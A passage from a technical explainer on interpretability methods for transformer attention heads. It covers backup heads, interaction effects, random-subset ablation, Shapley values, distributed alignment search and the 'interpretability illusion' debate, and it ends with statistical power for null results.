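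3. With the primary set gone, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$. Removing $b$ now costs the whole of $w$, and removing $n$ still costs nothing.

The proof shows that such a pair of heads can exist, but real backups may differ. GPT-2 small's backups are only partly idle, since they contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. The proof also leaves out measurements that relate a head to other heads or to particular words. Backup 10.6, for example, contributes only 0.07 to the margin but gives 29% of its attention to the right name. A probe might well decode the name from such a head while the head is idle, just as a probe finds both copies in the redundant case.

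Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by several scores. They report how well each score separates the backups from the other heads, as an AUC (short for AUROC):

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Damage from removing the head alone | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.76 |
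| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |
| Growth in effect, with matched wrong sets as $S$ | 0.40 |

The last row tests whether any disturbance of similar strength would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change to the output and depth. Removing these sets pushed the backups slightly below the middle of the ranking, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disrupts the model. Normalisation does not produce the result either, since the AUC rose to 0.98 when they held its scaling factors at their original values.

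With only eight backups among 141 candidates, a ranking can reach an AUC of 0.94 and still place many other heads near the top. Here, only four of the first eight heads are backups. The list of backups also came from an experiment that removed the same name movers, which makes the test somewhat circular. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list of five idle heads using only the intact model's attention, weights and direct contributions. On that list, growth scored 0.98 and single ablation 0.44. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a measure could also score well just by favoring those layers. Among the heads in those layers, growth still reaches 0.91, against 0.69 for single ablation.

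The evidence is weaker beyond this task. In twelve tests on four kinds of primary head, growth correlated positively with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also ablated four induction heads in each of eight other models, then added ten more heads to the ablation. Heads chosen by growth always did more damage than random ones. Heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than those chosen by growth in three of the eight models, and heads chosen by a gradient-based method did slightly more on average.

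The method must also start from a primary set of heads. Any one to three of the name movers will work, but adding four unrelated heads to them lowers the AUC from 0.94 to 0.74. If single-head tests have found no head that carries V, a researcher has no primary set to condition on and must search over groups instead.

### OR pairs and AND pairs

The comparison of joint and single damage has a name, the interaction. For two heads with single damages $D_1$ and $D_2$ and joint damage $D_{12}$ it is

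$$I_{12} = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

For a larger group it is the joint damage minus the sum of all the single ones, which is 1.30 − 0.67 = +0.63 for the eleven heads in GPT-2 small. Conditional co-ablation measures the same thing if we treat the primary set as one unit. Since $\delta_{u \mid S} = \delta_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta_S$, the change in a head's effect is

$$\delta_{u \mid S} - \delta_u = \delta_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta_S - \delta_u$$

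The right-hand side is the interaction between $u$ and the whole set, calculated on the full list of scores. Testing the candidate with the whole set takes fewer runs than testing it with each primary head separately. In GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, while testing every pair of candidate and name mover takes 567 and gives a slightly lower AUC of 0.93.

Two extreme cases show what the sign means. In an OR pair, either head is enough for the model to succeed. In an AND pair, the model needs both. Let performance be 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails. A researcher can remove heads from the intact model, or start with both heads removed and restore them:

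| Pair | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing both | Interaction | Gain from restoring one | Gain from restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing single heads therefore reveals the members of an AND pair but misses those of an OR pair. Restoring single heads does the reverse, because one member of an OR pair is enough to recover the performance, while one member of an AND pair has no effect without the other. Gong and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that combines the two procedures to find OR-like paths that standard searches miss.

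With all four combinations of the two heads, a researcher needs only one of the procedures. Write $f_{11}$ for the performance with both heads, $f_{10}$ and $f_{01}$ with one, and $f_{00}$ with neither. Then

$$I_{12} = f_{10} + f_{01} - f_{11} - f_{00}$$

and the same calculation with gains in place of damages gives exactly the same number with the opposite sign. A paper that reports an interaction should therefore say whether it removed heads or restored them.

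Two heads can behave almost like an AND pair even if they don't both carry $V$. Examples are the heads $V+N$ and $N$, or a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it.

The interaction also depends on the measure of performance. For the two active copies described earlier, removing both heads lowers the margin by twice as much as removing one, so the interaction is zero. Measured by accuracy, the same heads form an OR pair, because accuracy falls only when both are removed. Something similar happens with the 64 pooled heads with independent noise, although none of them is a backup for another. The drops in accuracy from removing each head alone add up to about 12 points, but removing all 64 together lowers accuracy by 38 points. The totals differ because losing a little of a strong signal barely changes accuracy. Measuring the margin avoids this problem, at least if the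 later layers only add up what the heads write.

### When joint damage is smaller than the sum

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that recognises jets, or sprays of particles, produced by top quarks. It has 16 heads for processing particles, four in each of four layers. They measured damage as the drop in the model's average score for "top quark" relative to the alternative. For two heads in the first layer, the single damages add up to 2.24, while the joint damage is 0.73. Rai and Ganguly call the pair redundant because they think each head partly compensates when the other is missing, but such compensation would make the joint damage larger than the sum of the single damages.

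If the heads compensated for each other, as the name movers and their backups do, the interaction would be positive, because removing either head alone would do little damage and removing both would do a lot. Here the individual damages add up to 2.24 and the interaction is −1.51, so the joint damage is only 0.73. Removing at least one of the heads alone must cause damage of 1.12 or more, which is worse than removing both. From the sums that Rai and Ganguly give for other pairs, the individual damages work out to 1.51 and 0.73. Once the more important head is gone, removing the other apparently undoes about half of the damage.

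An AND pair has a negative interaction, but its joint damage would be about as large as the larger single damage. A floor on performance can likewise stop the second removal from doing further harm, but it cannot make that removal helpful. The result could be real if the second head's output is useful only when combined with the first head's and otherwise disrupts later layers. The two heads would then be complementary, which is nearly the opposite of redundant.

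These figures may also have a simpler explanation, which is that an error in the code let only one of two masks take effect within a layer. The joint damage of 0.73 is the same as the damage from ablating the less important head alone. Rai and Ganguly tested 15 pairs, and in all four pairs with both heads in the same layer, the joint damage equals the smaller single damage to within rounding. None of the eleven pairs from different layers shows this pattern, and their interactions are much closer to zero, between −0.44 and +0.02. A masking error would produce exactly this result, and it would be easy to check for by confirming that both heads' outputs are zero during the joint ablation.

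Rai and Ganguly's other argument for redundancy is that the average outputs of the two heads point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92). But heads with similar average outputs can still differ in how their outputs change between a top quark and anything else. The pairwise ablations don't support the claim of redundancy, which would have been visible if the table had listed the damage from ablating each head alone instead of the sum.

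### Removing random subsets

Removing heads in pairs is not enough if three or more heads can replace each other. The number of possible groups grows too fast to test them all, so a common solution is to remove many random groups and estimate each head's contribution from the results.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to find which heads carry information from an image to the text. The models had to name the main object in a photograph. Kim and colleagues blocked a head by replacing the keys and values it receives from the image with average ones. Blocking heads one at a time revealed little in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

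They then blocked random groups and recorded the score each time. Let $x_h$ be 1 if head $h$ works normally and 0 if it is blocked, and scale the score so that it is 1 with all heads working and 0 with none. They fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat f(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates what head $h$ adds on average when a random selection of the other heads is missing. Across ten models, the regression explained at least 77% of the variance on average.

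That is a good fit, but strong interactions are still possible. If we block each head in a single OR pair half the time, the regression gives both heads a coefficient of 0.5 and explains two thirds of the variance. The results for an AND pair are the same. The method finds the heads in both kinds of pair, whereas neither removing nor restoring single heads finds both. But the coefficients do not show which kind of pair it is. Adding a term for the product $x_1 x_2$ would distinguish them, because its coefficient is −1 for the OR pair and +1 for the AND pair, but with 1,024 heads there are more than 500,000 such products.

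Another result from Kim and colleagues does indicate how the heads interact. They ranked the heads by coefficient and counted how many they had to leave working, with all others blocked, for the score to exceed 0.8, and how many they had to block, with all others working, for it to fall below 0.2. If the heads' contributions simply added up, the two numbers would be the same, since blocking the heads that supply 80% of the score would leave 20%. The second number was much larger, especially in bigger models. OR-like redundancy would produce this difference, which is better evidence of such redundancy than the coefficients are.

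How many heads to remove at a time is an important choice. With $k$ interchangeable copies, a head makes a difference only when all the others are missing. If each head is missing with probability $r$, its expected coefficient is

$$\theta = r^{\,k-1}$$

For eight copies and $r = 0.5$, this is 0.008, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. Removing 90% of heads instead of 50% raises it to 0.48. But each head in an AND pair needs its partner to be present, so the same change lowers each head's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1. It is therefore best to repeat the experiment at several removal rates.

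Kim and colleagues say their method requires a lot of computation. Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as it has coefficients, so a model with 1,024 heads requires more than a thousand runs for every image. Penalised regression can work with fewer if most heads contribute nothing, but that assumption is risky when the question is whether many heads contribute a little.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid choosing a removal rate. Start with all heads removed, restore them one by one in a random order, and note how much performance rises when head $h$ returns. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all orders:

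$$\phi_h = \text{average over orders of } \left[f(\text{heads before } h, \text{ and } h) - f(\text{heads before } h)\right]$$

The values of all heads add up to the difference between the intact model and the model with no heads. Eight interchangeable copies each have a value of 1/8, because only the first one restored makes a difference, and each copy is first in an eighth of the orders.

The name movers and backups give a real example if we treat each group as a single unit and consider only these two groups. Removing the name movers causes a drop of 0.28 when the backups are present and 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 when they are missing, an average of 0.64. For the backups, the drops are 0.30 and 1.02, an average of 0.66. By this measure the two groups are about equally important, although the backups do much less in the intact model. The measure describes what the model can do without some of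 its parts, not how it normally produces "Mary", so whether it is the right one depends on the question.

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every possible subset of heads. That takes 4,096 runs over the prompts for the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small, which is feasible, but about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the heads, as Ghorbani and Zou did for neurons in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). Each order takes 144 runs, so 1,000 orders take 144,000. With that many orders, the estimate for a head that is one of eight copies would have a standard error of about 0.01. Like regression coefficients, Shapley values do not distinguish an OR pair from an AND pair, because each head gets half of the credit in both cases.

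### Matched control groups

Removing many heads usually damages a model, whatever those heads do. A claim about a group therefore needs a comparison with random groups that have the same number of heads from each layer. The layers need to match because heads at different depths have different effects. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are all in the last three layers, where heads can affect the output almost directly. A random group from the whole network would mostly contain earlier heads, so it would be a poor comparison.

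Rai and Ganguly show why a control is useful. They identified six heads that, with the other ten removed, still separated top quarks from other particles with an AUC of 0.953, against 0.979 for the full model. Among 200 random groups of six, the average was 0.869, but eight groups did at least as well as the chosen one. There are 8,008 possible groups of six, so several hundred would probably do as well, and the high AUC is not enough to show that they had found the heads responsible. The random groups were not matched to the chosen one by layer, and matched groups might have come closer still.

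Matching a control group on size and layer is the minimum. Removing a group can also do great damage because the model uses those heads for everything, so it helps to measure the effect on unrelated text. Gong and colleagues did this when they removed the name movers together with eight heads chosen by various methods. Accuracy fell to 18% when the eight heads were chosen by a gradient-based method and to 71% when they were the real backups, so selecting the most damaging group would have identified the wrong heads. Removing the gradient-selected heads also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the real backups.

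Controls become less useful as the group grows. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) groups heads into communities by how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One community contains all five induction heads and two of the three name movers. Removing it eliminates 94.7% of the model's in-context copying, but how much this reveals about the community depends on its size.

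Suppose, purely for illustration, that a community has 60 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A random group of 60 would share 25 heads with it on average. It would include about two of the five induction heads, and 94% of such groups would include at least one. The control would then remove part of the mechanism that it should leave intact. Excluding the community's heads from the control solves this problem but creates another. If the community has seven of the twelve heads in some layer, only five remain, so no matched group exists for that layer. And if removing any 60 heads destroys most of the model's ability to copy, both groups will score close to 100% and the comparison will show little difference. (The opposite outcome, a joint ablation that finds no damage, needs a detection limit before it counts as evidence of absence.)

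Smaller interventions within the community are more informative. Removing only the five induction heads shows how much of the 94.7% they account for, and matched groups of five are easy to find for comparison. Removing the whole community and then restoring those five shows whether they can copy without the other members. If they can, the others are not necessary for copying, although some may still be backups. To test for backups, the researcher can remove the five induction heads and then measure how much further copying falls when each other member is also removed.

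## Swapping the variable in many heads at once

Ablating a group of heads can show that a model depends on them, but not which property of the input they pass on. A swap, which gives the heads the value of V from another input, is a stricter test because it should produce a particular new answer. If a researcher removes the heads that carry the verb in the cat sentence, the model may split its probability between "sat" and "ran", or predict a word that makes no sense. If she gives those heads the value "ran" instead, the swap succeeds only if the model now predicts "ran".

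With the earlier margins of +3 for "sat" and −3 for "ran", removing all information about the verb should bring the margin to about 0, which is a recovery of 0.5. A successful swap should bring it to −3. A recovery well above 0.5 is therefore hard to explain by damage alone.

The simplest joint swap copies the complete outputs of all the heads in a layer. It needs no training, and it works for pooled heads as well as for the pair $V+N$ and $N$, since both heads receive the same new noise. But it also copies everything else the heads carry, so if the source sentence is "The dog ran on the rug. The dog", the swap may copy the animal as well as the verb. To copy only the verb, the researcher has to find the part of the head outputs that carries it.

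### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this, called distributed alignment search (DAS). In its simplest form it learns a single direction, a vector $d$ of length 1, in the concatenated head outputs $z$:

1. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task. Here it would be "find the verb that followed this animal earlier, then predict it".
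2. She collects pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and uses the causal model to work out the right answer for the base if V had the source's value and nothing else changed. For the cat sentence and the dog sentence above, the answer is "ran". If the dog had also "sat", the answer would stay "sat".
3. She runs the network on both inputs and replaces the base's component along $d$ with the source's:

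$$z' = z_{\text{base}} + \left(d \cdot z_{\text{source}} - d \cdot z_{\text{base}}\right) d$$

4. She lets the rest of the network run on $z'$ and adjusts $d$ by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. She tests the final direction on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 100% for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the causal model and the network. Lower scores are harder to interpret.

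The heads $V+N$ and $N$ show why the search must cover several heads at once. No direction within either head can transfer the source's $V$ without its noise, but the direction $d = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ across both heads can, because the noise cancels and the component along $d$ is $V/\sqrt{2}$. After the swap, the difference between the two heads equals the source's $V$, even if the two inputs have different noise.

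A variable may occupy more than one direction. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many directions to use, while Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number along with the directions.

Even a perfect score does not show that V is the basic unit. In one experiment, *Finding Alignments* located a variable for lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's), but its representation turned out to consist of smaller representations of the two words' identities. This resembles the XOR example, in which two heads hold the noun's number and the verb's number, and swapping both also swaps whether they agree.

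### Name position in layer 8 of GPT-2 small

The clearest example of a variable that scores well in a layer but zero in each head comes from the task in which GPT-2 small must choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* traced part of the mechanism to four S-inhibition heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8 (counting from 0). They write a signal that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second, which steers the name mover heads towards the other name. If a researcher swaps this position variable, the model should answer "John".

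Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched for this variable at the last token. They trained a separate direction for each site on 200 pairs of prompts and tested it on a sentence template that they had not used in training. In layer 8 they found:

| Site | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | about 11% |
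| Any single head | 0% |
| Heads 6 and 10 together | under 20% |
| Attention output (all 12 heads) | about 48% |
| MLP activations | 4% |
| Residual stream after the layer | about 69% |

They chose heads 6 and 10 by leaving out one head at a time, as they did for probes, and training a new direction on the remaining eleven. The score dropped most without head 6 or head 10, the layer's two S-inhibition heads. They then ranked the heads by the size of this drop and added them one at a time, training a new direction at each step. Head 6 alone scored 0%, and most of the gain came after they added head 10.

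Wu and colleagues conclude that name position is distributed and that all the heads are crucial for carrying all of it, which could describe pooled heads. They also suggest that the heads may need to act together before the information emerges, which describes synergistic heads. Their score cannot distinguish pooled heads from synergistic ones.

### What a score of 0% can hide

Interchange intervention accuracy counts only changed answers, so a shift too small to change an answer doesn't affect the score. Suppose the margin is 3 on every prompt and swapping any one of the twelve heads lowers it by 0.4. The margin is then 2.6, so the answer stays the same and each head scores 0%. Swapping all twelve lowers the margin by 4.8, to −1.8, and the score is 100%. In the cumulative design, the score would stay at 0% through the first seven heads and jump to 100% at the eighth.

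Synergistic heads could give the same two scores, for example if swapping the variable in any one head left the margin unchanged but swapping it in all twelve lowered the margin by 4.8. Measuring the margin as well as the answer would distinguish the pooled case from the synergistic one, because the single-head shifts add up to the joint shift only in the pooled case.

Real data from this task show how much the score can miss. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used the same model and the same kind of prompts and reported both measures for several swaps. A swap that reduced the margin by 14% on average changed 0.2% of the answers. One that reduced it by 47% changed 4%, and one that reduced it by 124% changed 55%. (A reduction of 100% leaves no preference between the names on average, and a larger one favours the wrong name.)

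These figures give only a rough scale for reading Wu and colleagues' results, because the swaps took place at different sites. A score of 48% for the whole attention layer would correspond to a reduction of about 115% in the margin. A single head could reduce the margin by more than a tenth and still score about 0%. Heads 6 and 10 could together reduce it by about 75%, roughly two thirds of the layer's effect, and still score under 20%. The scores therefore do not rule out the possibility that two heads produce most of the layer's effect.

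It also explains why the other ten heads can look important. When about half the answers change, many prompts are close to the point where the answer changes, so small contributions can affect the score. Leaving out a head that supplies 5% of the margin would lower the score by about four points, even though swapping that head alone would change no answers.

Part of the difference may also be noise from training. Each search lasted only ten passes over the 200 pairs. Wu and colleagues note that changing the order of the heads changed the results, although the order should not affect the best direction. Repeating each search from several random starting points would show how large this variation is.

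A second result from the same study suggests that a score of 0% is poor evidence of absence. Head 9 of layer 9 is the strongest of the name movers, the heads that copy the correct name, yet it scored 0% alone when the researchers looked for that name. They needed up to eleven heads to approach the best score. Since a head with a well-documented role can score 0% on this test, the same score cannot show that other heads have no role.

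Makelov and colleagues learned a direction for name position in the residual stream after layer 8 and measured how much each earlier head and MLP layer writes along it. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote amounts that depended on the order of the names. These amounts add up because the residual stream is a sum. This favours the pooled reading over the synergistic one, with the signal concentrated in a few heads. It also suggests that a probe on head 6 or head 10 alone would find name position, so this is probably not a case where the variable can't be found in any single head. Other heads may still make contributions too small to notice, or write along other directions.

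The learned weights are a less reliable guide to how widely the information is spread across heads. Wu and colleagues found that the more important heads had more nonzero weights when the method used one direction. The heads looked much more alike under Boundless DAS, which kept about 15% of the dimensions. How spread out the information appears therefore depends on how many directions the method may use.

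### Can a learned direction create the effect it measures?

A high joint score raises the opposite concern. A search over all twelve heads has 768 numbers to work with, and it only has to find a direction that changes the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden numbers and one output:

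$$x \;\rightarrow\; h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\rightarrow\; y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The output weights ignore $h_1$. They read $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always zero, and Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The signal seems to travel through $h_3$. Now take a base with $x = 1$ and a source with $x = 5$, so a successful swap should give an output of 5:

| Direction swapped | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
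|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction works perfectly, although neither of its parts does on its own. The two inputs differ along $h_1$, and the swap spreads that difference over $h_1$ and $h_2$. This moves $h_2$ to 2, a value it never has in a normal run, and the output weights turn that 2 into the missing 4.

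Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in the MLP of layer 8. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found no important role for this MLP in the task. It has 3,072 hidden activations, and its output matrix maps them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. They split the learned direction into the part that the output matrix reads and the part that it ignores, and swapped each separately. They did the same in the residual stream, where they counted a part as read if the queries of the three name movers depend on it:

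| Swap | Reduction in margin, MLP | Reduction in margin, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at the site | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Part that later weights read | 14% | 128% |
| Part that later weights ignore | 0% | 14% |

The direction learned in the residual stream hardly depends on the ignored part, but the one learned in the MLP loses most of its effect without it. Swapping the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even larger effect. The search therefore succeeded more because of the MLP's place between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers than because of anything the MLP had learned. Using 100 directions instead of one did not solve the problem.

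Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because, they argue, activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may well include some of that variation. In the toy network, even $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, has an ignored part. The vector (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which the output weights read, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which they ignore. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test $h_3$ would be an illusion too.

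This calculation depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. The swap formula assumes a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues use unit vectors. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden numbers and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the illusion larger. But the mixed direction also passes the test, because its read part is the same vector once rescaled. This network has only one output, so its weights read only one direction and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones.

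Both groups acknowledge a deeper ambiguity in the toy network. If we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the mixed direction can become the one that carries the signal, while two others become the ignored and dormant ones. The network gives us no reason to prefer one set of axes. Makelov and colleagues reply that heads and MLP layers in a transformer are real boundaries with different functions, so descriptions that respect them deserve more weight. They accept that the MLP might instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, but consider this unlikely because their argument implies that such a pair would exist in every MLP between two communicating components.

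The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues consider the MLP direction a failure because it changes only 4% of the answers. They point out that a percentage reduction can look large when almost nothing has changed. For example, if the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the margin has fallen by half. The warning is fair in general, but the average margin here is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so changing one component will rarely change the answer. The same reasoning explains why the single heads Wu and colleagues tested scored zero.

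Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had learned directions that change a fact, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction can succeed just by producing one fixed answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model stores facts.

### Later work on unnatural activations

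In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, produce activations outside the range that the model produces by itself. They do not always treat this as a fault. A change is harmless to a claim about the output if later weights ignore it, or if it affects only the size of a signal when only the sign matters. A change does harm if it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher wants to know how the model normally works. Christopher Potts is an author of both this paper and the 2024 reply.

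One of their examples has four possible inputs to a small network, two from class A and two from class B. One hidden unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and its value is zero for all four inputs. The swap adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B input. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit rises to 0.5. It is then the only active unit, and it alone changes the classification to A. For the other class B input, the same swap succeeds through a unit that also responds to a real class A input. The outputs look equally convincing in both cases.

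Grant and colleagues also show that such a swap can appear harmless in one context and produce a third, unrelated answer in another. They therefore recommend testing swaps in several contexts and reporting how far the activations move from their natural range. They also added to the search a penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the score. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but does not exclude them.

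Whether to call the effect an illusion matters less than which claim it should support. If V is "used" at a site only when the model's normal computation depends on it there, a pathway that opens only during the swap is not evidence of use. A researcher who learns a direction across many heads therefore needs some further checks:

- She should test it on new names, places and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues found clear overfitting when they trained on only two names.
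- She should swap the parts that later weights read and ignore separately, each rescaled to length 1. The output matrix of an attention layer in GPT-2 small is square, so it may ignore nothing. She can instead use what particular later heads read, as Makelov and colleagues did with the name movers.
- She should compare the learned swap with a complete swap of the same heads, using inputs that differ only in V. A direction that works when the complete swap does nothing needs an explanation.
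- She should repeat the search where it ought to fail, such as in components with random weights.

Wu and colleagues did not report the second or third check for their twelve heads, so the ten heads other than 6 and 10 could raise the score partly through a dormant pathway. A complete swap of those ten heads would show whether they contribute in normal runs. The researchers did search some places where name position should be missing. At layer 7, they trained a direction on 16 earlier token positions together, which hold more than 12,000 numbers, and the direction scored only 3%. A large space alone therefore does not produce a high score.

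### Heads that did not transfer the operation

Measuring the margin or the probability of an answer makes small effects detectable, but it can also detect effects unrelated to V. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, the June 2026 study mentioned in the first section, tested for this in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It first identified heads whose removal damaged one kind of task, such as arithmetic or comparing dates, and showed that probes could read task information from them. It then copied the heads' activations between matched prompts that required different operations.

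For the clock-time head from the first section, copying its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying its state from another subtraction prompt raised the same kind of score even more, by 1.338. Unrelated answers rose as well, so the head was carrying something general about the source prompt. Without the second swap, the first could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the head holds the operation.

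Swapping five heads at once worked no better. In Mistral, removing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer on date questions by 0.90, and restoring their activations on the prompt recovered 98% of that loss. But copying the same heads' activations from a prompt that asked for the opposite relation changed the score of that prompt's answer by −0.006. In Llama, copying five heads' activations between questions about properties of digits changed the answer on only 1.3% of prompts, although a probe on one of those heads identified the property with 92% accuracy.

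The study ran the full set of controls in about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer in any of them. It also tested whether its methods could detect a transferable state. In Qwen, adding a vector known to encode a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A small transformer trained on addition and subtraction formed a compact state for the operation in one of three training runs. In that run, the intervention changed 94% of the answers, compared with 33% for the best random control. That state was in the residual stream, so neither result shows that the method would detect an operation held in attention heads.

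The paper does not conclude that the operation is absent, and its experiment could have missed one spread across many heads. It selected heads by how much damage removing each one alone caused, which tends to miss redundant heads, and it swapped at most five. If ten heads carried copies of the operation, swapping five would leave the other five with the original instruction. Swapping larger groups could test this, if each swap has its own control from a prompt with the same operation. The difference between the effects of the swap and its control should grow as the group includes more of the heads that carry the operation.

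## What must be shown before a variable is called absent

A probe that scores near 50%, an ablation that does not hurt performance and a swap that changes no answers are all null results. Each could mean either that the variable is absent or that the test could not have found it. Before calling the variable absent, a researcher has to rule out the second explanation.

### How much a failed test can tell

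Suppose a probe on one head scores 52% on 200 new sentences, half with "sat" and half with "ran". Near chance, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction, so it runs from 45% to 59%. That range includes both chance and the 56% accuracy of the weak heads in the pooled example.

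The chance that a test detects an effect of a given size is its power. To detect a head with 56% accuracy, the researcher needs

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + z_\beta\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44}}{0.06}\right)^2$$

sentences. For a two-sided test at the 5% level $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.84. This gives $((0.980 + 0.418)/0.06)^2$, or about 540. If she tests 64 heads and divides the 5% by 64 to limit false alarms, $z_\alpha$ rises to 3.36 and she needs about 1,220.

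With only 200 sentences, the power is about 40% for one head and 5% after the correction. If all 64 heads carry the verb this weakly, with independent noise, about three of them will pass the corrected test by luck, and she may report that the verb is located in those three. She could catch this mistake by averaging the 64 scores, because the average would be close to 56% with a standard error of less than half a point.

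These figures assume that each probe has already found the best direction in its head. A probe with 64 inputs would score only about 52% on such a head after training on 400 sentences, and about 55% after 4,000, according to the formula given earlier for joint probes. A power calculation for the test set alone is therefore too optimistic.

*Representation in large language models*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, argues that if all attempted probes fail, we have strong though defeasible evidence that the information is not present. That is reasonable if the probes would probably have detected the information if it were there. A test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate gives a null result 95% of the time when the variable is absent and 20% of the time when it is present. If absence and presence seemed equally likely beforehand, a null result raises the probability of absence from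 50% to 83%. A null result from the corrected test of one weak head on 200 sentences raises it only to 51%.

### Excluding effects that would matter

Equivalence testing asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains, researchers must choose and justify the smallest effect of interest before they see the data. The standard procedure then checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside that margin. (It uses 90% rather than 95% because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

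Suppose the margin is 5 points and a joint probe scores 51%. On 200 sentences its 90% interval runs from 45.2% to 56.8%, so the result is inconclusive. On 2,000 sentences it runs from 49.2% to 52.8%, which excludes 55%. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of sentences needed for an 80% chance of excluding a margin $\Delta$ is

$$n = \frac{0.25\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

or about 600 for 6 points and 2,400 for 3 points.

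The right margin depends on the claim. In a layer of 64 heads with independent noise, 3 points per head would matter, since heads that score 53% each could reach about 73% together. Even a much stricter margin on every head would not rule out synergistic encodings, so the sentences are better used for a joint test. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) shows how to justify a margin. It compared linear and MLP probes across ten models and allowed a difference of 0.03, twice a tolerance it had measured for differences between a model's best layers.

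Researchers who did not fix a margin in advance can still report which effect sizes their data exclude. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that an effect far too small to matter could differ significantly from chance. It therefore reports the tightest margin that its data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. One of its replications had a bound of ±0.427, which the paper describes as too wide to count as a null.

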